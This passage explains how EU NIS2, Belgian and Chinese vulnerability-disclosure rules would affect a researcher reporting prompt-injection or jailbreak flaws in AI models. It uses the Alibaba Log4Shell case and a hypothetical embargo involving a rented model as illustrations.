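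In the EU, a finder who fears the vendor can ask to report a flaw anonymously to a national response team, which NIS2 requires each member country to name as coordinator for disclosure. The team must protect the finder's anonymity, follow up on the report and coordinate disclosure with the vendors. The directive defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in a digital product or service that a cyber threat can exploit, so it should easily cover prompt injection. Jailbreaks raise the same doubts as they do under the US Act.

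Anonymity does not make the research legal. The directive encourages countries to protect good-faith researchers but leaves criminal law to each country, so a finder could be safe in one and face charges in another. Belgium protects researchers who meet certain conditions, including reporting promptly to the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and not publishing without the centre's agreement. This protection is valuable to a cautious researcher, but the publication rule removes a finder's main leverage over a slow vendor.

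Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a company that provides software or hardware in China must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The duty applies even if no one has exploited the flaw, so the ministry can learn of it months before a fix exists.

The same rules generally bar finders from publishing before the vendor has released a fix. A finder who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess it with the vendor and report to the authorities. Finders also may not exaggerate the danger, publish tools made to exploit the flaw, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor. That last restriction would make it hard for a Chinese researcher to involve CERT/CC, or to warn foreign developers about a jailbreak in another company's model.

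A case from late 2021 suggests that the authorities expect early notice of vulnerabilities. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used open-source library, and reported it to the library's maintainers abroad, as finders are supposed to do under coordinated disclosure. In December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry.

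The Chinese rules can affect an embargo that starts outside China. If Tarn rented its model from a Chinese developer, Lind's report to that developer could reach the ministry two days later, and she could not control who saw it next. Microsoft dealt with a similar risk by giving some security firms less detail until patch day. Lind could ask Tarn to restrict automatic sending first and tell the developer afterwards, but every other company using the model would wait longer for protection.
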